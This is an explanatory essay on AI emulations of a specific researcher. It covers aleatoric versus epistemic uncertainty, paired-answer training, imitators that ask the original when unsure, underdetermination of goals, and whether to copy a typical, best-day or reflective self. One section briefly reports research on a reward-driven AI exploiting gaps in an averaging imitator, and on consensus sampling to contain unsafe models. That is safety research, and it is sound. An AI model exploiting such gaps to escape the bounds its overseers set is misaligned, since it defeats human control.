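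If a person is torn, a faithful emulation should reproduce that, because it is part of her within-person spread. If she has a settled preference that the model hasn't captured, the uncertainty is model ignorance, which the builders should try to remove. Statisticians call her variability aleatoric uncertainty and the model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. A predicted probability of 50% doesn't show how much of each it contains.

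### Splitting the variance

Call one specific hypothesis about how the researcher thinks a person-model. Each person-model gives some probability *p* that she chooses a proof. If we score a proof as 1 and an experiment as 0, the law of total variance splits the uncertainty about her choice as follows:

*total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p*

The average of *p(1 − p)* is the variance within the person, meaning how much she would vary if we knew which person-model was true. The variance of *p* is the variance between person-models, meaning how much their predictions differ.

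If she is torn, the only person-model gives *p* = 0.5. The variance within her is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and there is nothing for that model to disagree with. If she is settled, one person-model gives *p* = 1, another gives *p* = 0, and each is equally likely to be true. Neither leaves any variance within her, since 1 × 0 = 0. But both predictions lie 0.5 away from their average, so the variance between them is 0.5² = 0.25. She could also lean one way without being settled:

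| The researcher | Possible values of *p* | Within the person | Between person-models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Leaning, direction unknown | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Settled, choice unknown | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why one answer per problem is not enough

Collecting more answers does not help show whether she is torn or settled if she answers each problem only once. Take *n* different problems on which the emulation predicts 50%. If she is torn about all of them, every possible sequence of *n* answers has probability 0.5ⁿ. Now suppose she is settled on every problem, but the builders think each preference is equally likely to be for a proof or an experiment, whatever she prefers on the others. Every sequence again has probability 0.5ⁿ, so her answers cannot favour either hypothesis.

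This proof assumes that the builders have already used every pattern they can find. If she always chose proofs for problems about networks, the builders would soon see that in her single answers, and the emulation would stop predicting 50% for those problems.

Two independent answers to the same problem do distinguish the cases. They agree with probability *p² + (1 − p)²*, which is 0.5 if she is torn and 1 if she is settled. If she were torn on ten such problems and answered each twice, the chance that all ten pairs would match is 1 in 1,024. The variance within her is half the rate at which her paired answers disagree. For example, the leaning researcher's answers disagree 32% of the time, which gives the 0.16 in the table.

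Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues make the same point using X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024). A model may give a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast because the scans are ambiguous, or because it can't distinguish clear cases that need a cast from clear cases that don't. With one doctor's label per scan, these situations look identical. With two labels per scan, the ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of yes and no equally often, while the clear ones produce only matching pairs.

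A second doctor can reasonably supply the second label there, because the aim is to predict what doctors decide. An emulation of one researcher, however, needs two independent answers from her. If she is evenly torn between two answers, but half the time she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her pairs agree 75% of the time and the calculation gives only half of her real variability.

### Training a model on pairs

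Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They compare the model to a student in an exam, who benefits from looking at someone else's answer only if they don't already know the material. So they train a model to predict two independent answers to each question, showing it one while it predicts the other. If seeing an answer changes the prediction, the model was missing something about where the answers come from.

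They measure the missing part with the formula *p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))*, where *p(y)* is the probability the model gives to an answer *y*, and *p(y | y)* is the probability it gives to *y* when the other answer is *y*. For the torn researcher, one answer doesn't change the probability of the other, so the result is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the settled researcher, one answer reveals the other, so the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. These are the between-model variances in the table.

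Johnson and colleagues prove that this works whenever the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs it predicts with a given probability occur that often. The formula then gives the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Their proof requires no assumptions about how people produce their answers.

One experiment used pictures, some of them hard to identify, that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. The best model estimated its own squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, its estimate was still 0.014, but its actual error was 0.148.

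Another experiment is closer to imitating a researcher. Expert players crossed a frozen lake and always knew where the unsafe patch was, but the imitator could see the patch only half the time. An ordinary imitator would learn to cross at random when the patch was hidden, because experts often cross. The imitator trained on pairs rejected those paths and went around the lake. It could detect that the experts' routes depended on information it lacked, even though it had never seen an expert fall in.

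Pairs of answers don't capture everything about a person's variability. The researcher might lean 75% towards one approach on every problem, without the builders knowing which, or she might be settled on a quarter of problems and evenly torn on the rest. Her pairs would agree 62.5% of the time in both cases. To see a difference, the builders would have to ask her each problem four times. Her answers would then split three to one on 47% of problems in the first case and 38% in the second, and the builders would need about a hundred such problems to be fairly confident which case was true. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to any number of answers per problem and show that pairs are enough to split the variance, but finer detail requires more answers.

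### Problems a person can meet only once

The researcher can face the thousand copies for the first time only once. Johnson and colleagues' method partly gets around this because it needs pairs of answers only for training. On a new problem, the model generates a guess at her answer, and the method measures how much the model's probability for that guess would rise if she had already given it. But the guarantee holds on average over problems like those in training, not for each problem. A model trained on pairs of her quick answers to short questions could be badly wrong about a month of open research. Ahdritz and colleagues regard the need for repeated answers as inherent to the task, and note that some health outcomes occur only once per patient.

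Panels that ask the same people the same questions for years are one possible substitute. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has run for 41 years. They argue that such panels give a model genuine within-person variation. Their best simulations scored 78.8% for closeness to people's real answers on questions the models had not seen, but their measures compare single answers or differences between people, so they don't show whether a simulated person varies as the real one does. Differences between answers given years apart also mix real changes of mind with occasion noise.

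Similar problems can help the builders guess her answer. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate how 500 people would rate 250 films. For each film, the method held back all the real ratings, learned from the simulated ratings how that film related to the others, and applied this relationship to people's real ratings of the other films to predict the missing ratings. The correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.516, compared with 0.349 for the simulated ratings alone. This is encouraging because the method can work even when the simulated individuals are inaccurate. But no one rated the same film twice, so the method reduces ignorance about people's ratings without measuring how much each person's ratings would vary.

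Ten similar problems are not equivalent to ten attempts at the same one. If the researcher tried a proof on five of them, she may have been torn every time, or she may have been settled every time because only five looked provable to her. Repeating the similar problems some months later would tell these cases apart, though she may still be unusually torn or unusually settled about the thousand copies.

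More of the same data may not reduce a model's ignorance of a person. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example involving a hidden coin. All the training data come from one setting, where the answers are random and don't depend on the coin. The question is about another setting, where the answer is whatever the coin shows. A million more observations from the training setting leave the probability of heads at 50%, but a single observation from the other setting reveals which side the coin shows.

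The researcher's papers could all be about single models. Another fifty of them might then reveal nothing about how she approaches models that talk to one another, whereas a short conversation about one such problem might settle it. Young therefore divides ignorance into the part that more of the same data would remove and the part that only a different kind of data would. If the builders' uncertainty stops falling as they add more papers, what remains may still be ignorance rather than her own variability.

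### Asking the original when person-models disagree

If the builders can't remove their ignorance in advance, the emulation can ask the researcher for help when it matters. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that does this. It learns while it acts, in a world that never restarts, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. At each step, it proceeds as follows:

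1. It keeps a list of person-models, each with a weight for how probable it is, and updates the weights whenever the original makes a choice.
2. It ranks them by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. These are the credible person-models.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any credible person-model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
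4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the original to choose.

For example, there might be three credible person-models of the researcher:

| | Theory | Experiment | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Person-model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person-model C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lowest probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7. The imitator chooses theory half the time, runs an experiment 20% of the time, never declines on its own, and asks the researcher the remaining 30% of the time.

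This rule treats variability and ignorance differently. If every credible person-model gave 50% to a proof and 50% to an experiment, the imitator would pick at random and never ask, which is appropriate because the researcher really could go either way. If one person-model gave 100% to a proof and another gave 100% to an experiment, the lowest probability for each option would be zero, so the imitator would always ask.

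As long as the true person-model is among the credible ones, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action can't be higher than the researcher's own. The imitator therefore never takes an action by itself more often than she would, and never takes one she would never take. The combined results can still differ from hers. If person-model A is true, she chooses theory 60% of the time when asked. The imitator chooses theory by itself 50% of the time and asks her 30% of the time, so together they choose theory 68% of the time (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6). They run experiments 29% of the time and decline 3%, whereas she alone would decline 10%. This difference disappears as the credible person-models' probabilities converge.

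Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's chance of asking shrinks towards zero over time, although it may never stop asking completely. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the original in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Their upper bound on its probability falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the original, so the bound is weak for events that are merely uncommon.

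The guarantees need several assumptions:

- **The list contains the truth.** One of the person-models has to match the original exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this will often be unrealistic.
- **The threshold is low enough.** The chance that the true person-model ever drops out of the credible set is at most *α* divided by its starting weight, and nobody knows that weight. If it is 1%, an *α* of 0.0001 keeps this chance below 1%.
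- **The setting is fair.** Neither the world nor the original may react differently depending on whether the imitator or the original chose an action.
- **The original is available.** She has to answer whenever the imitator asks.

When *α* is set cautiously low, the guaranteed limit on how often the imitator asks is enormous, because it grows with the cube of 1/*α*. In practice, the imitator may ask much less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested it on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models of the agent and asked the agent about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the candidates included the true model of the agent, and no list containing the true model exists for a real researcher.

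In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, alignment researchers debated how many questions would be needed. Paul Christiano described a case in which each wrong person-model is wrong about a different decision. Each answer then eliminates only one model, so a thousand person-models could require about a thousand questions. Cohen agreed this was possible but thought it absurdly unlikely in the real world, where a single observation would rule out a large share of the wrong models. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a scheme that would need fewer questions if the person-models that could do harm had little weight compared with the true one. Christiano doubted that anyone could count on this.

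### When nobody can be asked

If the researcher has died or has no time to answer, the imitator still has a 30% probability left over. Scaling up the other probabilities until they add up to 1 would make it choose theory 71% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.7), more often than any of the three person-models predicts.

The imitator could instead average the person-models, which would make it decline 7% of the time even though person-model B never declines. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why averaging becomes dangerous in new situations. An averaging imitator can't yet rule out many actions the original would never take, so it must give them some probability. A second AI system rewarded for results and told to stay close to the imitator can then exploit those actions. They recommend the imitator that asks for help but note that computing it exactly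 is infeasible, so nobody can yet test the proposal properly.

The imitator could also stop whenever it would have asked. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a related method to combine several AI models when some of them may be unsafe. The combined system either answers or abstains, and it needs the safe models to overlap enough in the answers they would produce. Stopping seems the safest choice for an emulation too, but the emulation has to report clearly why it stopped. The researcher sometimes declines problems because they look badly posed, so a user could easily mistake a stop caused by missing information for her judgement that the problem is badly posed.

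The emulation also learns nothing when it stops. The imitator's questions become rarer only because the researcher's answers rule out wrong person-models. Without those answers, the emulation will keep stopping at the same kinds of problem, which are likely to be the new ones people wanted an emulation for.

### Criticism of the two-way split

Whether something counts as variability or ignorance depends on how much detail we include. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random in ordinary life but more predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, how much variation counts as the researcher's own depends on which details of the occasion the builders leave out.

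Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual definitions of a model's ignorance contradict one another. Their main example is the settled case, where two hypotheses remain, one giving a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Ignorance is then at its maximum if we measure it by how much the hypotheses disagree, but close to its minimum if we measure it by how many remain. Both measures are useful to someone building an emulation, since the disagreement shows that a guess is likely to be wrong and the short list shows that one question to the researcher would settle the matter. But if the builder reports only "high" or "low" ignorance, readers can't tell which measure was used.

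Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Builders who calculate both in the usual ways may be measuring nearly the same thing twice, which is a good reason to collect pairs instead.

Some uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question rather than from the researcher's own variability or the emulation's ignorance of her. She might look for a proof if "works" means that the safety test never fails on a thousand copies, but run an experiment if it means that the test usually succeeds. The emulation can know what she would do under each meaning without knowing which one the user intends. Kirchhof and colleagues call this underspecification and recommend asking the user a follow-up question, as the researcher herself probably would.

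The amount of uncertainty also depends on what people want to decide. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong, then measuring uncertainty as the loss we expect even if we choose as well as our beliefs allow. In the example with three person-models, a manager may need to know only whether the researcher would take on the problem at all. Under the three person-models, the chance of this is 90%, 100% and 90%. If the imitator had only to accept or decline, it would accept 90% of the time and ask 10% of the time, instead of 30%.

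*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) adds a separate term for bias, which compares beliefs with something outside the model. The variance formula has no such term because it describes only the person-models and how they differ. If all three person-models put the researcher's chance of choosing theory at 60% when it was really 20%, the variance between them would be zero, and the imitator would carry on without asking her.

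## Different models of a person that fit the same writings

An imitator that chooses among person-models is limited by the models on its list, and several of them may fit the researcher's papers equally well. Suppose that whenever a question called for an experiment on many large models, she looked for a proof instead. In one person-model, the rigour model, she did this because she loves rigour. In another, the budget model, she would have preferred the experiment but never had the computing power. Both fit every paper she has written. Then computing becomes cheap, and someone asks her about the thousand copies. The rigour model predicts that she will look for a proof, while the budget model predicts that she will run an experiment.

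Philosophers call this underdetermination. The evidence fits more than one theory, and the theories differ about something nobody has observed yet.

As in Young's example of the hidden coin, more evidence of the same kind won't help. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses as follows:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one ÷ its probability under the other)*

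If both models give every paper the same probability, someone who starts at even odds is still at even odds after a hundred papers. One paper from a summer when a company lent her a large computing cluster would be better evidence than all of them. If the rigour model gave a 90% chance that she would write a proof even with the cluster, and the budget model gave 30%, a proof would move the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the rigour model, and a second proof under the same conditions would move them to 9 to 1.

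### Grue emeralds and the meaning of "plus"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined after it.

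Goodman's answer was to prefer terms that people have long used in successful predictions, such as "green". This rules out contrived models of a person, such as one in which the researcher likes proofs until the end of 2027 and experiments after that. It does not help us choose between rigour and budget as the researcher's motive, because people often use both to explain each other's behaviour.

In 1982 Saul Kripke published a puzzle, drawn from Wittgenstein, about what a person means. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 says that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both meanings. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person settles which one they meant.

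Kripke denied that being disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 is what makes someone mean plus. He argued that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would say can't determine what they should say. If an emulation only has to do what the researcher would do, it only needs her dispositions. But if its builders want it to apply her standard of rigour more reliably than she does, they have to decide which of her past judgements were mistakes.

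### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result about AI systems that try to work out what people want from what they do. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function *R* gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns that reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases. Together they produce the policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

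*p(R) = π*

Even an observer who knows *π* perfectly can't recover *R*, because for any reward function at all there is some planner that turns it into exactly this behaviour. The researcher's preference for proofs could have any of these explanations:

- She wants rigorous results and plans well.
- She wants quick results and wrongly expects proofs to be quicker.
- She wants to avoid rigour and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.

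The last explanation is hardly more complex than a sensible one, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to the program for a sensible explanation (*p*, *R*) gives a program for (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the opposite of what the sensible explanation says and fails to get any of it.

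Some bad explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. For example, one explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the researcher does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it must include details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

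All of these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so an emulation can do what the researcher would do whichever explanation is correct. The differences between them matter when someone tries to improve the emulation, for example by making it better at planning. Better planning leads to better proofs if she wants rigour, but to experiments if she wants quick results. Even a complete record of her behaviour wouldn't be enough to determine which of these improvements would be faithful to her.

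### Equally accurate models in machine learning

Underdetermination is a practical problem in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. (Kirchhof and colleagues use the same word for ambiguous questions.) D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, the models did equally well on the ordinary test but differed on tests of specific behaviour. Misleading training data can't be the whole explanation, because it should have made all the models fail in the same way.

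The same thing happened when Yang and Park trained 278 small models that differed only in their random seed (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 2026). The training data covered 5,175 cities, with statements such as the distance between two of them, and the models' final training losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then taught each model to work out the angle between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the tests mixed the two. The models' best accuracy on these tests ranged from 7% to 50%.

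Yang and Park also tried to pass this ability from a good model to two poor ones. Training the poor models to reproduce the good model's outputs made the models agree more closely, but accuracy on the new task stayed at about 7%. Training them to reproduce the good model's internal representation of the cities raised accuracy to 27% and 28%. Someone who builds an emulation from the researcher's papers has only her outputs to copy. The cities are an artificial setting, but copying internal representations also helped in two small models of ordinary text.

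Statisticians call a set of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected forecasting models whose errors were within 5% of the best model's. In one example, 75 of 173 such models predicted Bitcoin's price would rise over the following week, and the other 98 predicted it would fall.

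Models can also differ internally and still make mostly the same predictions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 78 scoring rules for predicting which people released from Catalan prisons would return. The rules gave quite different weights to the same facts, but two rules picked at random made the same prediction for 91% of people and disagreed mainly about borderline cases. This is reassuring for problems like those in the record, because the people in the test came from the same prison system as those in the training data and were assessed on the same 43 facts. The rigour and budget models would also agree on problems like the researcher's old ones, and would differ only once computing became cheap.

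*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where models reach the same decision on different grounds. An evaluator could compare which parts of the record each model of the person relies on, but according to the paper, differences found this way are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

### How much earlier papers help on a new topic

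Gu and colleagues' study is the most direct test of how far a person's papers determine their approach to something new. Language models had to reconstruct how AI researchers approached their newest topic, which was typically about two years more recent than their earlier work. The benchmark contains 3,422 papers, but the main experiments use only 100 of the 217 researchers, those whose papers doctoral students had annotated by hand. The students extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction.

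Across five conditions, the models received no history, papers by other researchers chosen at random, the researcher's own papers on earlier topics, the researcher's papers on the new topic, or the researcher's actual account of the problem.

Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, scored the results from 1 to 5 for five kinds of consistency with the researcher: starting assumptions, strategy, pattern of reasoning, choice of words, and avoidance of approaches the researcher had criticised. Averaged over all five, the scores were:

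| | No history | Other people's papers | Own earlier topics | Own papers on the new topic | Actual account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.71 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.52 | 3.36 | 3.56 | 4.03 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.81 | 4.02 | 4.17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Papers on earlier topics raised the average by at most 0.05, while papers on the new topic raised it by 0.21 to 0.51. The researcher's own earlier papers gave better results than other people's papers, which Gu and colleagues take as evidence that the models respond to who the author is. But most of that gap exists because other people's papers lowered the scores. The researcher's earlier papers did raise one score, for avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised, by 0.02 to 0.21 in all four models. This makes sense because authors often state their criticisms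 openly, whereas readers have to infer their motives.

The scores are a rough measure of fidelity. GPT-5.1 scored higher with no information about the researcher than Llama 3.1 did with the researcher's actual account, so GPT-5-nano was probably giving higher scores to good research writing in general. Comparisons within a row are safer, but some of the benefit of same-topic papers may come from learning about the topic rather than about the researcher. Giving the models other people's papers on the new topic would have separated these two effects, but no condition did this.

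The doctoral students who rated a sample of the results agreed with one another only moderately (0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged that GPT-5.1 carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 4% of cases when it had papers on the same topic and in 2% when it had only papers on earlier topics. Newer models may do better, but papers on earlier topics seem to determine little of how a researcher would think about a new one.

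A researcher's writings are more useful for predicting what they will read. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) tested systems that ranked 2.33 million earlier works as possible citations for a researcher's next paper. The researcher's own past papers were a better guide than papers by others working on similar topics. In 30% to 37% of cases, the systems' top 100 included a work that the researcher had never cited before. These papers clearly contain information about the individual, but what someone reads does not determine what they do with it. The researcher could cite the same works in a proof or an experiment.

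### What narrows the options

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An emulation could use the same assumptions. They would rule out the model of a researcher who secretly hates rigour and fails at everything, and would make quus-like rules very unlikely.

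These assumptions would not settle the choice between rigour and budget, since both are ordinary human concerns. People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about which choice in a gamble was rational.

Knowing what people in a field have in common also leaves their choice of method open. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four computing fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. They shared problems and motivations with the human papers far more often than concrete approaches and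 research plans. Making the group of agents up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. The study compares communities, not individuals, but the choice between a proof and an experiment is a choice of approach, where the agents were weakest.

Richer records are a better answer. Gu and colleagues note that discussion, revision and a field's conventions shape published papers, and that people rarely write down their thinking step by step. The researcher's notebook might contain a plan for an experiment, a cost estimate and the words "can't afford this". If such a page is ten times as likely under the budget model as under the rigour model, finding it moves even odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the budget model. *MirrorMind*'s design can take in personal notes and transcripts as well as papers. Rejected ideas are especially useful because finished papers leave them out.

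Some stated reasons are more trustworthy than others. If she says in a talk that she loves rigour, she might be giving a flattering account of what her budget forced on her. A failed grant application for more computing power is stronger evidence, because she is unlikely to have spent weeks writing it if she didn't want to run the experiment.

### Disagreement and agreement among person-models

When several models of a person still fit the record, their builders can run all of them on the new problem and compare the results. If the rigour model starts a proof and the budget model starts an experiment, the answer depends on something the record doesn't settle. The builders can treat the disagreement as a warning and, if possible, ask the researcher.

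*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of equally accurate models can give a good estimate of how much such models disagree, if the set is diverse. In one test, a small set came close to the result from roughly two million models. For an emulation, building a few models of the person with deliberately different motives would therefore be better than generating hundreds of variations on one model.

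*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) supports treating disagreement as a warning. In it, 31 simulated personas judged how similar stories were. Personas were more often right on items where they gave the same answer each time, with an average correlation of 0.42 between consistency and accuracy. Their stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.07). Disagreement between personas also indicated which items were difficult. But the test had correct answers, so it can't show directly that disagreement indicates where an emulation would depart from its original.

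Builders should compare whole plans as well as single steps. In Albini and colleagues' data, how far apart two forecasts were at individual times was a poor guide to whether they moved in the same direction. Two models of a person could similarly give nearly the same answers to a list of short questions and still lead a project to different results.

Agreement among person-models is weaker evidence than it looks, especially if they all run on one base model, the language model that the builders adapt to the person. Suppose five person-models have to choose between a proof and an experiment, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, their unanimous answers would be right 98.6% of the time. If all five repeated the base model's default, their unanimous answers would be right 70% of the time. If they repeated the default on half of all problems and erred independently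 on the rest, their unanimous answers would be right 74% of the time.

A base model can strongly affect the personas that run on it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network on several base models. They could identify the base model behind a text from features of its wording 92% of the time, but the persona only 33% of the time (chance would be about 2%). Zhang and Ma found that richer profiles often brought simulated people's writing closer in meaning to that of real people, but did not remove a non-human signature from its wording. Both findings concern wording, so a shared base model might affect research decisions less. But if the base model tends to favour proofs for problems about many interacting systems, every person-model built on it may inherit that tendency, and the builders could mistake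 it for the researcher's own.

Using several base models helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer, as were more accurate models. When small models estimated quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear extra correlation within model families, but errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models.

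Singh and Castillo's scoring rules show that models can agree and still be wrong. The rules agreed with one another 91% of the time, but the ones the search started from were right about only 65% of the people in the test, and the rules largely made the same errors. Person-models that all predict a proof could likewise all be wrong about the researcher.

If the models of a person disagree and nobody can ask her, the emulation can still give a conditional answer. It could report that she would look for a proof if she chose theory for its rigour, but would run an experiment if she had avoided experiments only because of their cost. Someone who later learns her reason, for example from a grant application, will then know which prediction to use.

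## Typical, best-day or reflective self as the target

Even builders who knew exactly why the researcher prefers proofs would have to decide which version of her to copy. Her typical self is a little tired, checks some of her steps and leaves others unchecked. Her best-day self appears a few times a year and produces much better work. Her reflective self is who she would be with more time, more information and careful thought, and might do something she has never done.

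Medical ethicists face the same problem with the substituted judgment standard, under which a surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen if competent. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the Patient Would Have Decided*, argue that this standard is indeterminate because it doesn't specify the imagined patient's level of competence, mood, beliefs or circumstances. The surrogate could picture the patient when last competent, at her most capable, in her typical state or in an idealized one, and each might lead to a different treatment.

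*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* argues that none of these versions of the patient is an obvious default. Someone who declined slowly may already have been deciding badly when last competent. A patient who was mildly depressed for most of his life might typically be too apathetic to decide at all. An idealized patient has never existed, so it is hard to see how following that patient's choice would respect the real patient's autonomy.

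"What the researcher would have done" is incomplete in the same way. Suppose she usually starts on a proof, her drafts often rely on an assumption she hasn't checked, and she has written that she regrets the months she spent on proofs because experiments bored her. Whether her emulation's response to the thousand-copies problem is faithful then depends on the target:

| Emulation's response | Typical self | Best-day self | Reflective self |
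|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that assumes, without checking, that the copies are identical | Faithful | Unfaithful, because she would have caught the assumption | Unfaithful |
| A careful proof without that assumption | Faithful as an occasional success, but not if every run is this good | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| A well-designed experiment | Faithful in some runs, since she sometimes runs experiments | Unfaithful if her best work is always a proof | Faithful |

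### Whether tiredness and bias belong in the copy

Evaluators can test an emulation of the typical self against what the researcher actually does. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, quote the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who wrote that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". By that standard, a faithful emulation must perform worse when the researcher would be tired. Such an emulation is useful to someone who wants to predict the researcher's reviews or estimate how often she will miss a flaw. It is much less useful to Wentworth, who wants the research, because producing it doesn't require simulating the effects of a bad night's sleep.

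Removing her tiredness could change what she does as well as how well she does it. Suppose she is tired a quarter of the time, and declines 25% of new problems when tired but only 5% when rested. Overall she declines 10% (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05). An always-rested emulation would decline half as many. Some of the extra problems it accepted would be good ones that she had been too tired to take on. Others might be badly posed problems that she accepts only when rested, and on those the rested emulation would show worse judgement than the tired original.

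Biases are harder to deal with because they affect her every day, and an emulation without them might no longer resemble her. The builders could remove just the biases she would disown. She would probably disown a habit of sticking too closely to the first number she hears and defend her fondness for proofs. But then the builders are using her reflective self to decide what belongs in her typical self. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the builders can't work out from her behaviour alone which parts of it are mistakes.

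The record may also make the researcher look better than she usually is. In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli argued that people perform at their maximum when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to try hard, and only have to keep it up briefly. They perform typically under the opposite conditions. The researcher wrote her papers and gave her interviews knowing that others would judge them. An emulation trained on these could be more careful than she usually is, even if its builders were aiming for her typical self. Abandoned drafts and old versions of her code would be better evidence of her ordinary habits.

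### How good a best day is

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared how fast and accurately supermarket cashiers scanned items over whole shifts (typical performance) with how they did in short timed checks (maximum performance), and found little relation between the two. Across later studies of various jobs and tasks, the correlation between typical and maximum performance averages about 0.42. If both are normally distributed, then of two people, the one with the higher maximum also performs better on a typical day only about 64% of the time. Someone choosing which researchers to emulate might therefore pick different people depending on whether the target is typical or best-day performance.

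Effort explains part of the gap. Klehe and Latham studied 167 MBA students, whose classmates rated their teamwork over a term and during five days when the students had reason to do their best. The students' knowledge and skills predicted both sets of ratings, but their motivation predicted only the ratings for the term. Motivation here includes what people choose to do and how long they persist. If researchers are similar, an emulation that always works at full effort would show what the researcher can do but hide many of her choices, such as whether to try a proof, run an experiment or decline a problem.

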